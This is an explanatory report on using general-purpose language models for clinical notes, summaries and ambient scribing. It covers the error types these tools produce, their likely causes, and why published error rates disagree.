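# Using general-purpose language models on patient records without fine-tuning: errors, audit and validation

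## What does it mean to run a general-purpose model on patient records?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on enormous collections of writing, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is one that its developer trains on broad text and sells for many uses. The same model can tidy a marketing email or draft a discharge letter from a patient's chart and an instruction. Hospitals and clinics now use these models for clinical documentation, meaning the notes, summaries, letters and codes that record a patient's care. They often use them off the shelf, which means that nobody changes the model's weights (the internal numbers set during training) and users can steer it only through the prompts, examples and documents they put in its input.

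### What a record holds and who relies on it

An electronic health record contains both structured data and free text. Laboratory results, vital signs, medication lists and diagnosis codes are stored in tables with fixed columns. The free text includes admission notes, daily progress notes, specialists' opinions and letters from other clinics. Clinicians often copy text forward from an earlier note, so one sentence can appear a dozen times and can stay in the record after it is no longer true. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, cite earlier research in which notes grew 60% longer over a decade, and other work in which clinicians spent more than five minutes reviewing each chart.

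Nearly every American patient has an electronic health record. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of US hospitals and 91% of physicians had adopted a government-certified system by 2024, up from 9% and 17% in 2008. Most of the people who rely on a record are absent when it is written. They include the family doctor who takes over after a hospital stay, the night-shift doctor who has never met the patient, billing staff, researchers and other hospitals. Patients can also читать their records online, and 99% of US hospitals offered this in 2024, according to *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain* (Becker's Hospital Review). A language model that later summarises the record will also take in whatever an earlier model wrote there.

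### One discharge summary, step by step

Suppose a 74-year-old woman goes home after six days in hospital with pneumonia. On the third day her kidney function fell and the team stopped one of her blood-pressure tablets. Her family doctor needs to know that they stopped it and why. The hospital uses software to draft discharge summaries.

The software or the doctor using it chooses which documents go to the model. Kahl and colleagues tested a chart-summary tool at UC San Diego Health, built into the record system of Epic, the largest US vendor. The tool used only three kinds of document (hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes), and users chose among them from a list. If nobody selects the day-three progress note, the model doesn't receive the reason for stopping the tablet.

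A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure it in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The San Diego tool used an off-the-shelf version of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, with a window of 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 English words) for input and output together. One physician complained that the limit had cut a summary down to two notes. Windows are now much larger, so a whole hospital stay may fit. Kahl and colleagues give 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.1, but they caution that a larger window takes more time and money to process and can add confusion to the output.

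The prompt is an instruction placed before or after the records, such as "write a discharge summary for the family doctor; list every medication change with the reason". Its wording affects the output, but in many products the clinician never sees it. At San Diego, every site used the same fixed prompt. Kahl and colleagues think this probably caused some of the gaps that physicians noticed, because an emergency doctor and a family doctor want different things from the same chart.

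To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the whole input and the draft so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the draft and repeats the calculation, several hundred times for a one-page summary. The model produces the name of a drug by the same procedure as the word "and". The procedure doesn't check each finished sentence against the chart, though a supplier can add that step afterwards.

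The doctor then edits the draft, checking it against the chart or memory. If the draft doesn't mention that the tablet was stopped, that would be an omission, which means the output leaves out relevant information in the source. If it attributes the decision to a cardiologist who never saw the patient, that would be a fabrication, which is content the source does not support. Many studies call this hallucination. The omission would also be a major error, one that could change diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrects it, because the family doctor may well renew the old prescription.

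Once the doctor signs the generated text, it enters the record under the doctor's name. Kahl and colleagues write that the physician must verify the summary and would be liable for acting on an error in it. Unless the system also stores which model, prompt, source documents and human edits produced the text, the signed version looks like any other note.

### Adding knowledge without retraining

A general-purpose model starts with no information about the patient or the hospital. Besides pasting whole documents into the prompt, a hospital has two common ways to supply this information without changing the model's weights.

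One approach is retrieval, which Rubio Jan, Wu and Ive (2026) tested on a small scale in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Precision Querying and Retrieval-Augmented Knowledge Extraction*. Their software cut a clinical note into chunks of 400 tokens, each overlapping the next by 50 so that a sentence on the boundary would appear whole in at least one. A second, smaller model turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converted the user's question in the same way, found the chunks with the closest embeddings and put them into the language model's prompt. On questions drawn from 50 passages of a single note, GPT-4o mini answered 78% correctly and the older Flan-T5 Large 76%, both used off the shelf. These percentages are weak evidence about today's products, because the models are small by current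 standards and the test covered only one note. With this design, when the search misses the right chunk, the model has to answer without it.

This kind of retrieval suits prose. For tables, Rubio Jan and colleagues had models write a short program to query the data. Finding a group's median age, for example, required first calculating ages from dates of birth. GPT-4o mini's output exactly matched the expected answer for half of 30 questions, while the output of Llama 3 8B, a small model run locally, did so for 3%.

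The other way is to put worked examples in the prompt. A hospital might include two old charts, each followed by a summary that its doctors considered good, and then the new chart. The model tends to follow the same pattern, including the headings and length.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples from one field or task, which changes its weights. This affects every later request, whereas a retrieved document or a worked example affects only the request that contains it. Without fine-tuning, a hospital can still change an off-the-shelf system's behaviour in an afternoon by rewriting the prompt or adding a folder of documents, but testers will have no new model version to alert them to the change.

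### What clinicians use the models for

The most visible use is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Others work from text already on file:

- chart summaries, for a clinician meeting a patient for the first time or after a long gap;
- discharge summaries and referral letters;
- data extraction, which turns prose into fields, for example pulling a tumour's stage out of a pathology report;
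- suggested billing and diagnosis codes;
- draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal.

In practice, one system may be used for several tasks. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital runs on its own servers, inside its Epic system. It uses Qwen3-235B with retrieval over patient data, local documents and medical literature; the abstract mentions no fine-tuning. In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, summarising, looking up information and drafting notes made up more than 70% of interactions. The hospital then opened the assistant to all staff, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it over five months.

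### Three routes into the clinic

**A general chat tool** is the simplest route. A clinician copies text from the chart, pastes it into a chat window and types a request. According to VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), staff of the US veterans' health system do this with two tools that one of its AI leaders called "not purpose-built as clinical solutions". The clinician chooses the records and writes the prompt, so two colleagues on the same ward may in effect be using different systems.

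**A function built into the record system** takes those choices away from the clinician. The San Diego tool is an example, and Epic has been adding more. In July 2026 Mount Sinai Medical Center became the first health system in Florida to launch Epic's own ambient tool for inpatient nurses (Pennic, 2026, *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic’s Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing*). In August Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to start using an Epic tool that pulls insights from patient records for outpatient visits (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). The vendor typically chooses the prompt and the model, so a hospital can test one configuration and expect its staff to use the same one.

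**A specialised product built on a general model** comes from a separate company and connects to the record system. Most well-known ambient scribes arrived this way. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians at five academic medical centres used Ambience, DAX Copilot or Abridge alongside Epic. The company may have fine-tuned the underlying model, added prompts and checks, or done both, and the buyer often cannot find out which.

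The distinction between chat tools and built-in functions is already becoming less clear. In 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare gained a connection to Epic, which brings it much closer to a built-in function. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) discusses this connection.

### What assurance asks for

Assurance is evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the pneumonia patient's hospital, the claim might be that no more than an agreed share of signed summaries contain a major error when this model, with this prompt and these kinds of note, drafts summaries for adult medical patients and a ward doctor edits every draft. The evidence could be an error count on a sample of the hospital's own discharges. This is local validation, which means testing a tool on the records, staff and workflow of the place that will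 use it. The hospital would also have to explain why next winter's patients will resemble the sample, and what it will do when the supplier replaces the model. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of physicians said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time.

A general-purpose model is harder to test than software that does one job, such as measuring from an ultrasound scan how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. A tester can compare several hundred of those measurements with experts' measurements and calculate a meaningful error rate. A discharge summary has no single correct version to compare against, because two good doctors would write different summaries of the same stay. Whoever writes the prompt also sets the task, so the range of tasks is open-ended, and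 good results on discharge summaries are weak evidence that the model will do well at suggesting medical codes.

*Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medical devices, notes that products built on general-purpose language models sometimes perform outside their intended purpose, whether or not a user prompts them to. A tool meant only to summarise might add a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. A tester who checked only the expected kinds of output would miss that error, whether or not the product is legally a medical device.

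A hospital can reduce the problem by allowing only one model version, one prompt and a short list of note types. The system then starts to resemble a single-purpose device, and a test result stays valid for longer. The drawback, as the San Diego tool shows, is that specialties with different needs have to share one prompt. The evidence also applies only to the locked configuration, not to a chat window on the same computer, even if it runs on the same model.

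A poor score on a medical licensing exam would be a reason to doubt a model, but a high score leaves open most of the question of whether it can work reliably from patient records. An exam question presents a short, accurate case with the relevant facts already picked out, and has one right answer. Drafting from a chart means finding those facts among hundreds of pages, some of them copied and out of date, and leaving out nothing that matters. A model could correctly answer an exam question about which tablets harm failing kidneys and still list one as current after it was stopped, because the admission note listed it. Exams also test the model alone, while patients are affected by the whole system. The San Diego tool, for example, could fit only two notes into a summary, and better medical knowledge would not have fixed that.

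### How widely clinicians use them

AI use is already common among US physicians, though surveys measure different things. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, and 72% reported at least one use of AI. The survey's headline figure of 81% counts any awareness or use of AI in the practice. The most common use, summarising research, does not necessarily involve patient records.

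| Use reported by US physicians | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' portal messages | 9% | 19% |

More recently, Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported that over half of physicians surveyed by Doximity, which has a commercial interest in the subject, said they use AI daily. That figure includes literature searches. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* covers a market-research survey of executives at 120 US health systems, in which 75% reported at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% a year earlier.

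*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) measured the adoption of ambient scribes using Epic's own customer data rather than a survey. It found that 1,744 of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic (62.6%) had adopted one by June 2025. Those 1,744 are about 27% of all US hospitals, and adopters that use another vendor's records would add to that share. The count is generous because it includes any hospital whose parent health system had installed a scribe or was still installing one.

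Clinicians also often don't use the scribes available to them. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes an academic health system that offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. By the end of March, 20.1% of visit notes included the scribe's text. In the research behind Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, only 32% of the clinicians who had taken up a scribe used it in more than half of their visits.

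## What kinds of mistakes do the models make, and what causes them?

AI-drafted notes tend to go wrong in a few recurring ways, which patient-safety researchers have begun to classify. *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose et al., 2025) separated errors in a system's input from errors in its output, and tried the classification on a patient-facing chatbot and an ambient scribe. Later audits of scribes have used its four classes of output error. One such audit, *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley et al., 2025), applied them to draft notes from two commercial scribes whose underlying models are undisclosed. For that audit, medical residents read out scripts based on real outpatient visits while a researcher played the patient.

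| Class | Meaning | Example from Biro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The note leaves out key information | An ear examination that doesn't mention which ear |
| Addition | The note includes inappropriate or irrelevant information | A drug for flare-ups, though the patient hadn't mentioned having any recently |
| Wrong output | The note gets something wrong | A contrast agent linked to the wrong test |
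| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is correct but doesn't suit the clinical context | Repeated mention of steroid injections that had no bearing on the visit |

The same classes include far more dangerous errors. Many of the clearest examples come from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The study ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes, whose underlying models are again undisclosed. Other examples come from patients who contacted Healthwatch England, the country's statutory patient watchdog.

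**Omissions.** In one consultation Fox and colleagues used, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a new prescription without the allergy status. In another, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the advice without the diagnosis. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Healthwatch England case in which a summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

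**Additions.** A patient with chest pain answered the allergy question inaudibly, and the scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Fox and colleagues point out that this could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone who may be having a heart attack. Two of their three products also wrote up telephone consultations as though the doctor had physically examined the patient. In one of those calls, the doctor said an examination wasn't possible, but the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. In a Healthwatch England case, the note recorded the doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

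AI scribes have recorded the wrong drug, dose or test result. One changed Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, to cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. It also replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. Another scribe halved the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Healthwatch England heard of a swap between two drugs with similar names, and of a patient whose summary reported demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. According to Stanciuc, the test result had read "null demyelination" and the scribe had dropped "null".

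Chart summaries contain errors too. Kahl and colleagues write that a summary by off-the-shelf GPT-4 at UC San Diego changed a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, from moderate to severe. However, the physician's comment that they print describes the opposite error, with severe stenosis in the cardiology note and moderate stenosis in the summary. The direction matters because doctors often consider replacing the valve once the narrowing is severe. Ten physicians commented on 147 of the tool's summaries and reported hallucinated or erroneous information five times, missing information 46 times and confusing information 20 times. These counts aren't error rates, because the physicians chose what to comment on.

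**Irrelevant or misplaced text.** A San Diego physician preparing for a patient's colonoscopy got a summary that listed bunions and chicken pox. Misplaced text can be more serious. In one consultation studied by Fox and colleagues, a doctor gave sudden weight gain as a reason to make urgent contact, but the scribe attached the warning to the instruction for booking a routine visit. Fox and colleagues classify this error as wrong output, so the classes overlap.

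Fabrication also falls into more than one category of the scheme, since it can appear as either an addition or a wrong output. Taylor and colleagues (2026) divided errors differently in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asking physicians to look for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias.

Fox and colleagues also found an error that fitted none of their categories. A doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied. The scribe had recorded a decision that the doctor had already reversed, rather than inventing a treatment or dropping a "not". Two of the three products made this mistake, but both made it on the same consultation, so it may be rare.

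All these classes describe errors in the finished text without identifying their causes. A missing allergy looks the same to a reader whether the microphone didn't pick it up, the language model left it out, or nobody gave the model the relevant document.

### Speech-recognition errors and language-model errors

A typical ambient scribe uses a speech-recognition model to turn the recording into a transcript, then a language model to turn the transcript into a note. The language model doesn't receive the audio, so it has little chance of recovering a drug name that the first model transcribed incorrectly.

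Language models also make mistakes when the transcript is accurate. Fox and colleagues played audio to two of the products they tested but gave the third a written transcript, so the third product's errors can't come from mishearing. It dropped the doctor's stated diagnosis in 22 consultations, recorded the retracted splint as applied and moved the weight-gain warning to the routine booking. It left out diagnoses with both note templates the auditors tried, and neither of the other products made this error often enough to form a similar group. Fox and colleagues therefore attribute the missing diagnoses to the third product's note format.

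When a product takes in audio, it is rarely possible to tell from the final note whether the speech recognition model or the language model made the mistake. Cetraben and cetirizine sound alike, which suggests a speech recognition error, but a language model could also have replaced an unfamiliar name with a common one. It is equally hard to tell from the published account which model dropped "null".

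Clinics may not be able to find the cause of an error. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes an Australian patient whose urologist's letter said that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. The urologist corrected the letter and suspected a dictation or transcription error, but couldn't determine how the claim got there.

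An experiment can separate the effects of transcription and note-writing. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of noise to copies of 272 recorded English consultations between clinicians and simulated patients, about 52 hours in all. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed every copy, and Qwen3-235B turned the transcripts into structured notes. Both models were off the shelf. The language model's prompt and settings stayed the same, so any change in the notes had to come from the changed audio.

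The researchers compared the notes with lists of clinical facts that physicians had checked. GPT-5.2 scored each note from 1 to 5 as an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's text). Notes that scored 1 or 2 counted as unsafe, meaning they contained at least one major error that could plausibly increase the patient's risk.

On clean recordings, 13.6% of notes were unsafe. The researchers then added steady background noise from settings such as offices, cafeterias and traffic, with the speech about 30 times as powerful as the noise. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, rose only slightly, from 16.5% to 17.3%, but the share of unsafe notes doubled to 27.2%. When they increased the noise's power tenfold, the word error rate reached 20.6% and 40.4% of notes were unsafe.

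Background speech was much more harmful. Even at its lowest level, 66.9% of notes were unsafe, and at its highest level 91.5% were. Some of the background speech appeared in the transcript as though the patient had said it. In one example, a patient with an aching ankle appeared to ask about blood in the stool and to report taking metformin, a diabetes drug.

Jiang and colleagues' other examples show how such a small change in the word error rate can do so much harm:

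- "I don't see that larger circular rash" lost its "don't";
- three or four flights of stairs became three or four steps, which turned mild breathlessness into a severe limitation;
- pain that had lasted two hours became pain that had lasted two days.

Each of these changes involves only a word or two, and they count no more towards the word error rate than a missing "um". A supplier's figure for transcription accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how safe the notes are.

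Jiang and colleagues also tried to fix this by having the language model attach an exact quotation from the transcript to each safety-relevant entry, then using software to delete entries whose quotation didn't match. Under the loudest steady noise, this cut unsafe notes from 40.4% to 33.5%. The gain was probably modest because a misheard sentence appears in the transcript, so the model can quote it exactly.

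The experiment shows that noise can cause unsafe notes in this pair of models. The percentages may differ for a commercial scribe in a real clinic, where the microphones and speech recogniser may be better and the noise isn't mixed in by computer. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors who tried a scribe in a simulation were surprised at how accurately it transcribed in noisy surroundings. This was only their impression, and they also noticed wrong doses and misspelt drug names.

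Some omissions start before either model runs. *Beyond human ears* points out that an audio-only scribe can't capture body language or visible distress. If a patient winces or points to the painful spot and nobody describes it aloud, the models have no record of it to include in the note.

### How language models go wrong

The causes of language-model errors are less certain. *AI Scribes*, an editorial by Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), lists the causes of scribe errors among the field's open questions. Most of the evidence is patterns in finished notes, from which researchers infer probable causes. Five patterns come up repeatedly.

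**Models sometimes fill gaps with plausible details.** In the recordings that Fox and colleagues used, some patients' names were inaudible. The products supplied names anyway, including "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug that nobody had mentioned. They also converted vague times into exact dates. A patient said that the pain "started yesterday", and the note gave the onset as mid-morning on August 9, 2026. The products had no access to a patient record, and one that could look up the patient's name would probably invent fewer names.

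The models may invent names and dates because they generate text one likely token at a time. In the notes a model learned from, a name or date follows the words that introduce one much more often than "not audible" does. The invented examinations may arise similarly, if a template has an examination heading and the model fills it with what the patient said about their symptoms. This explanation fits the pattern of errors, but it's a conjecture, because outsiders can't inspect the commercial products' prompts and models. Fox and colleagues also didn't count how often the products correctly marked something as unknown.

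Models can fill in much more than a missing name. Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) repeats a case from the British Institute of Radiology, first reported by the Health Service Journal, in which a recording stopped halfway through a consultation and the software "simply made up the second half".

Telling a model to include only what a note states doesn't necessarily stop it from speculating. Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, had off-the-shelf GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite psychiatrists' notes in language that patients could understand. They instructed it to include only information explicitly stated in the note, but still found speculation in 19 of the 20 rewritten notes they sampled. One note mentioned that the patient's family doctor was going on holiday, and the model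 added that this might affect the patient's ongoing care. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence of how often current models speculate.

**Models can lose a negation.** Medical notes list many findings that the patient doesn't have, and often only one short word, such as "no", marks a finding as absent. Speech recognition is a proven source of this error. Jiang and colleagues compared Whisper's transcripts with human ones and found at least one clinically relevant mismatch in negation in 19% of consultations, even with clean audio.

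It's less clear how often the language model is responsible. Fox and colleagues describe a patient with inflamed knees whose note recorded no swelling or redness, although the doctor had found both. Such errors appeared only in the two products that received audio, which suggests mishearing. The products differ in other ways, though, so this comparison can't confirm that.

**The models sometimes record plans, options and questions as things that happened.** One doctor planned an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which reception still had to arrange. The AI scribe recorded it as done in the clinic that day. Another doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. In a third consultation, the doctor asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the current doctor had discussed them. A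 colleague who reads such a note may look for a test result that doesn't exist, or assume that someone has already warned the patient.

Notes mostly record what has happened, in short, definite statements, while people in conversation propose things, hesitate and change their minds. A model that has learned the style of notes may turn a proposal into a completed action because notes usually read that way. That would also explain the retracted splint. Nobody has shown that this causes the errors in these products.

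**Missing material in a long record.** The San Diego chart-summary tool left things out in two ways. Its limit on input length excluded some notes, a limitation physicians raised in 27 comments. It also missed facts in notes that it had received. For example, one patient's summary omitted a kidney transplant assessment that was mentioned in one of the selected notes. A larger context window would fix the first problem but might not fix the second. Kahl and colleagues partly blame the fixed prompt, but they didn't test other prompts or measure whether omissions became more common as charts grew longer.

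A summary can faithfully repeat an error already in the chart, such as a stopped tablet that remains on an old medication list. Clinicians can make this worse by copying text forward, because the correction may appear in only one note. Wrenn and colleagues (2010), cited by Fox and colleagues, found that 54% to 78% of the text in hospital notes duplicated earlier notes. A model might also give more weight to a statement that is repeated often, but this is conjecture.

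The frequency of inherited errors is especially hard to measure because auditors normally compare the draft with its source, so an error copied from the source passes the check. For example, Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, compared each statement in 11 summaries that a commercial service (model undisclosed) had drafted at a Japanese hospital with the original medical records. To catch an inherited error, auditors would have to find out what was true of the patient, for instance by asking the patient or checking what the pharmacy dispensed.

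### Differences between patients, languages and specialties

Patients and doctors both report that AI scribes do worse with some people and some conversations. In Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), patients worried about regional accents, speech differences and consultations in a second language. One patient with a communication disability found that the AI-written notes in the NHS app matched neither what the patient remembered nor what the patient had meant to say. Only 44 people, all of whom chose to take part, sent in stories, so the stories can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

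*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease and colleagues, 2026) found that British family doctors also doubted AI scribes' accuracy, especially in complex and multilingual consultations. Of the 1,003 doctors who answered the August 2025 survey, 141 used a scribe, mostly Heidi Health, a commercial product. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) reports Blease's view that errors are more likely when several people are speaking, the medical history is complicated or the patient's English is limited. The survey collected doctors' judgements and didn't measure the errors in their notes.

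There are good reasons to expect error rates to differ between groups of speakers. A speech recogniser trained on few examples of an accent will probably transcribe it less accurately, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that a small rise in wrongly transcribed words could cause a large rise in unsafe notes. But their recordings were all in English, and they compared types of noise, not groups of speakers. A hospital can't assume that an average error rate holds for all its patients, and it has no published figure for how much worse the rate might be for a particular group.

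An AI scribe may leave out part of a patient's story even when the transcript is accurate. In a review summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* (2026), Seuren and colleagues warn that scribes could lose patients' own accounts and further disadvantage people whom health services already marginalise. At San Diego, a summary left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe mood condition linked to the menstrual cycle, although her doctors had changed her medication because of it. The physician who noticed asked whether the model was biased against including women's symptoms. One case isn't enough to tell, since the tool left out many other things too. A fair test would compare similar omissions in men's and women's charts.

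Psychiatric notes show why the specialty might matter. In Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues' study, the psychiatrists had written "No suicidality", which covers thoughts, intentions and behaviour. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote this to say that the patient didn't express suicidal thoughts, which is narrower. In another note, the patient struggled to set boundaries with their mother, and the model attributed the struggle to the patient's father. Much of a psychiatric record consists of judgements like these, which a reader can't check against a laboratory value.

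Translation may also have contributed to one of the model's errors in the study. A note contained a prescription for the antidepressant escitalopram with the code "n3", which in Germany denotes a package size. The model turned the code into an instruction to take the drug three times a day. The researchers had translated the notes from German into English before giving them to the model, but the code was left unchanged.

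Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues included no notes from other specialties, so their results don't show that models make more errors in psychiatry. All 63 notes came from one hospital's outpatient services, and the three psychiatrists who looked for errors agreed with one another less than researchers usually require. The psychiatrists found no omissions. The team thinks this may be because their prompt stressed keeping everything in the original note. The notes also averaged fewer than 90 words, so the model had much less to leave out than it would in a hospital chart.

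## How often are the notes wrong, and why do studies disagree?

Published error rates for AI-drafted notes range from under 2% to almost 100%. Some of that spread reflects real differences in models, prompts and recordings, but much of it comes from how researchers count errors. Some report the share of sentences with errors and others the share of notes, and each team sets its own threshold for what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues got rates of 28% and 97% from the same set of notes by changing the instruction they gave the reviewer.

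Many of the most detailed studies tested OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) or GPT-4o (2024). Much stronger models have since replaced both, so those error rates are out of date, though the methods are still worth understanding. The audit by Fox and colleagues is more current because it covers three commercial scribes as they were in June and August 2026.

### Errors per sentence

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had off-the-shelf GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock consultations, then checked the notes one sentence at a time. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 notes, to compare prompts and ways of processing the transcript.

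Fifty doctors checked the notes. Two of them checked each note, comparing every sentence with the transcript and then looking for relevant parts of the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

| | Sentences checked | Sentences with an error | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

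Fabrications were more likely than omissions to be major errors, but omissions were so much more common that they made up over three-quarters of the major errors. A hospital that measured only fabrications would miss most of the errors that could change a patient's treatment.

The rates in the table average good prompts with bad ones, so 1.47% isn't the error rate of any particular system. In one experiment, the model first broke the transcript into a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. Those 25 notes contained 54 of the study's 191 fabrications. The 1.47% also includes an experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes instead of the model.

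Prompt wording also made a large difference. One prompt included a warning that every decision was "life or death", and its 25 notes contained 4 major fabrications and 24 major omissions. A later prompt replaced the warning with writing rules, such as recording every important negative finding and always stating whether the patient has drug allergies. Major fabrications fell to 1 and major omissions to 10. Across four prompts for output in fixed fields, major omissions fell from 61 to none.

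Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful prompt design can bring a model's error rate below that of clinicians. However, they refined the prompts on the same consultations they used to measure the improvement, so the best prompts may do worse on new ones. Also, 25 notes are too few to show that major errors are rare.

### From sentences to notes

A doctor signs a whole note, so the share of notes with an error is often more useful than the share of sentences. The figures from Asgari and colleagues show how to convert one into the other:

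1. The 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences, or about 29 each.
2. If 1.47% of sentences contain a fabrication, a given sentence has a 98.53% chance of being free of one.
3. If a fabrication in one sentence makes a fabrication in the next no more or less likely, the chance that all 29 sentences are free of them is 0.9853 multiplied by itself 29 times, or about 65%.
4. The remaining 35% of notes would contain at least one fabrication.

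For the same set of notes, a supplier could therefore report that 98.5% of sentences are free of fabrication, while a critic could report that one note in three contains a fabrication.

The third step is the weakest, because errors tend to cluster. A given number of fabrications affects fewer notes when several fall in the same note. Errors clustered in the experiment with the list of facts, which had more than two fabrications per note, compared with about one for every three notes in the other experiments. Treating that experiment separately lowers the estimate from 35% to about 31%. Clustering within the other experiments would lower it further, but the published totals don't show how much there was.

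The same calculation gives about 17% of notes with a major fabrication and 47% with a major omission. The omission figure is probably much too high because these errors clustered heavily. Two of the 18 experiments produced 108 of the 286 major omissions.

### Errors in emergency department summaries

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted summaries that contained errors. They had two off-the-shelf models summarise the emergency doctor's note from each of 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The task was fairly easy because the department had discharged every patient without admitting them to the hospital, and the model received only one note, usually about 800 words long. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary against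 the note.

| Share of summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| A fabrication | 42% | 64% |
| An omission | 47% | 50% |
| A statement that contradicted the note | 10% | 36% |
| No errors | 33% | 10% |

GPT-4's 42% is almost thirty times the 1.47% from Asgari and colleagues, mostly because the two rates use different units. Converted to a rate per note, the 1.47% becomes around 30% to 35%. Differences in the tasks and reviewers could easily account for the remaining gap.

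Some of GPT-4's fabrications wouldn't have happened in a working hospital. To protect patients' privacy, UCSF had used software to remove identifying details from the notes, and it sometimes removed clinical words too. GPT-4 filled these gaps with guesses, which made up 15 of the 48 fabrications that the researchers sorted by type. One of these guesses was the most dangerous fabrication, attributing a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the actual diagnosis was migraine.

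Other fabrications would be just as likely with complete notes. GPT-4 invented outpatient follow-up with specialists 11 times, and 7 times it added advice that wasn't in the note about when to return to the emergency department. Such advice is often harmless, but invented follow-up could leave a patient waiting for an appointment that nobody booked.

A senior emergency physician rated how much harm each of GPT-4's errors could do, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57, and three errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. Two of those three were omissions, including one summary that didn't mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response.

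### Comparisons with clinicians' own notes

Clinicians' notes contain errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite a study by Moramarco and colleagues (2022) in which human-written notes averaged 1 error and 4 omissions. In Asgari and colleagues' own study, the model's notes averaged 0.4 fabrications and 3.8 omitted sentences. The two teams used different reviewers and definitions, so the slightly lower averages may not mean the model did better. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, the clinicians fabricated slightly more than the model and omitted less.

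Dictation software also made mistakes before language models came into use. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A hospital therefore needs to know whether an AI scribe is better or worse than the process it replaces.

Several teams have compared the two directly, usually with reviewers who didn't know who or what had written each text, and their results conflict.

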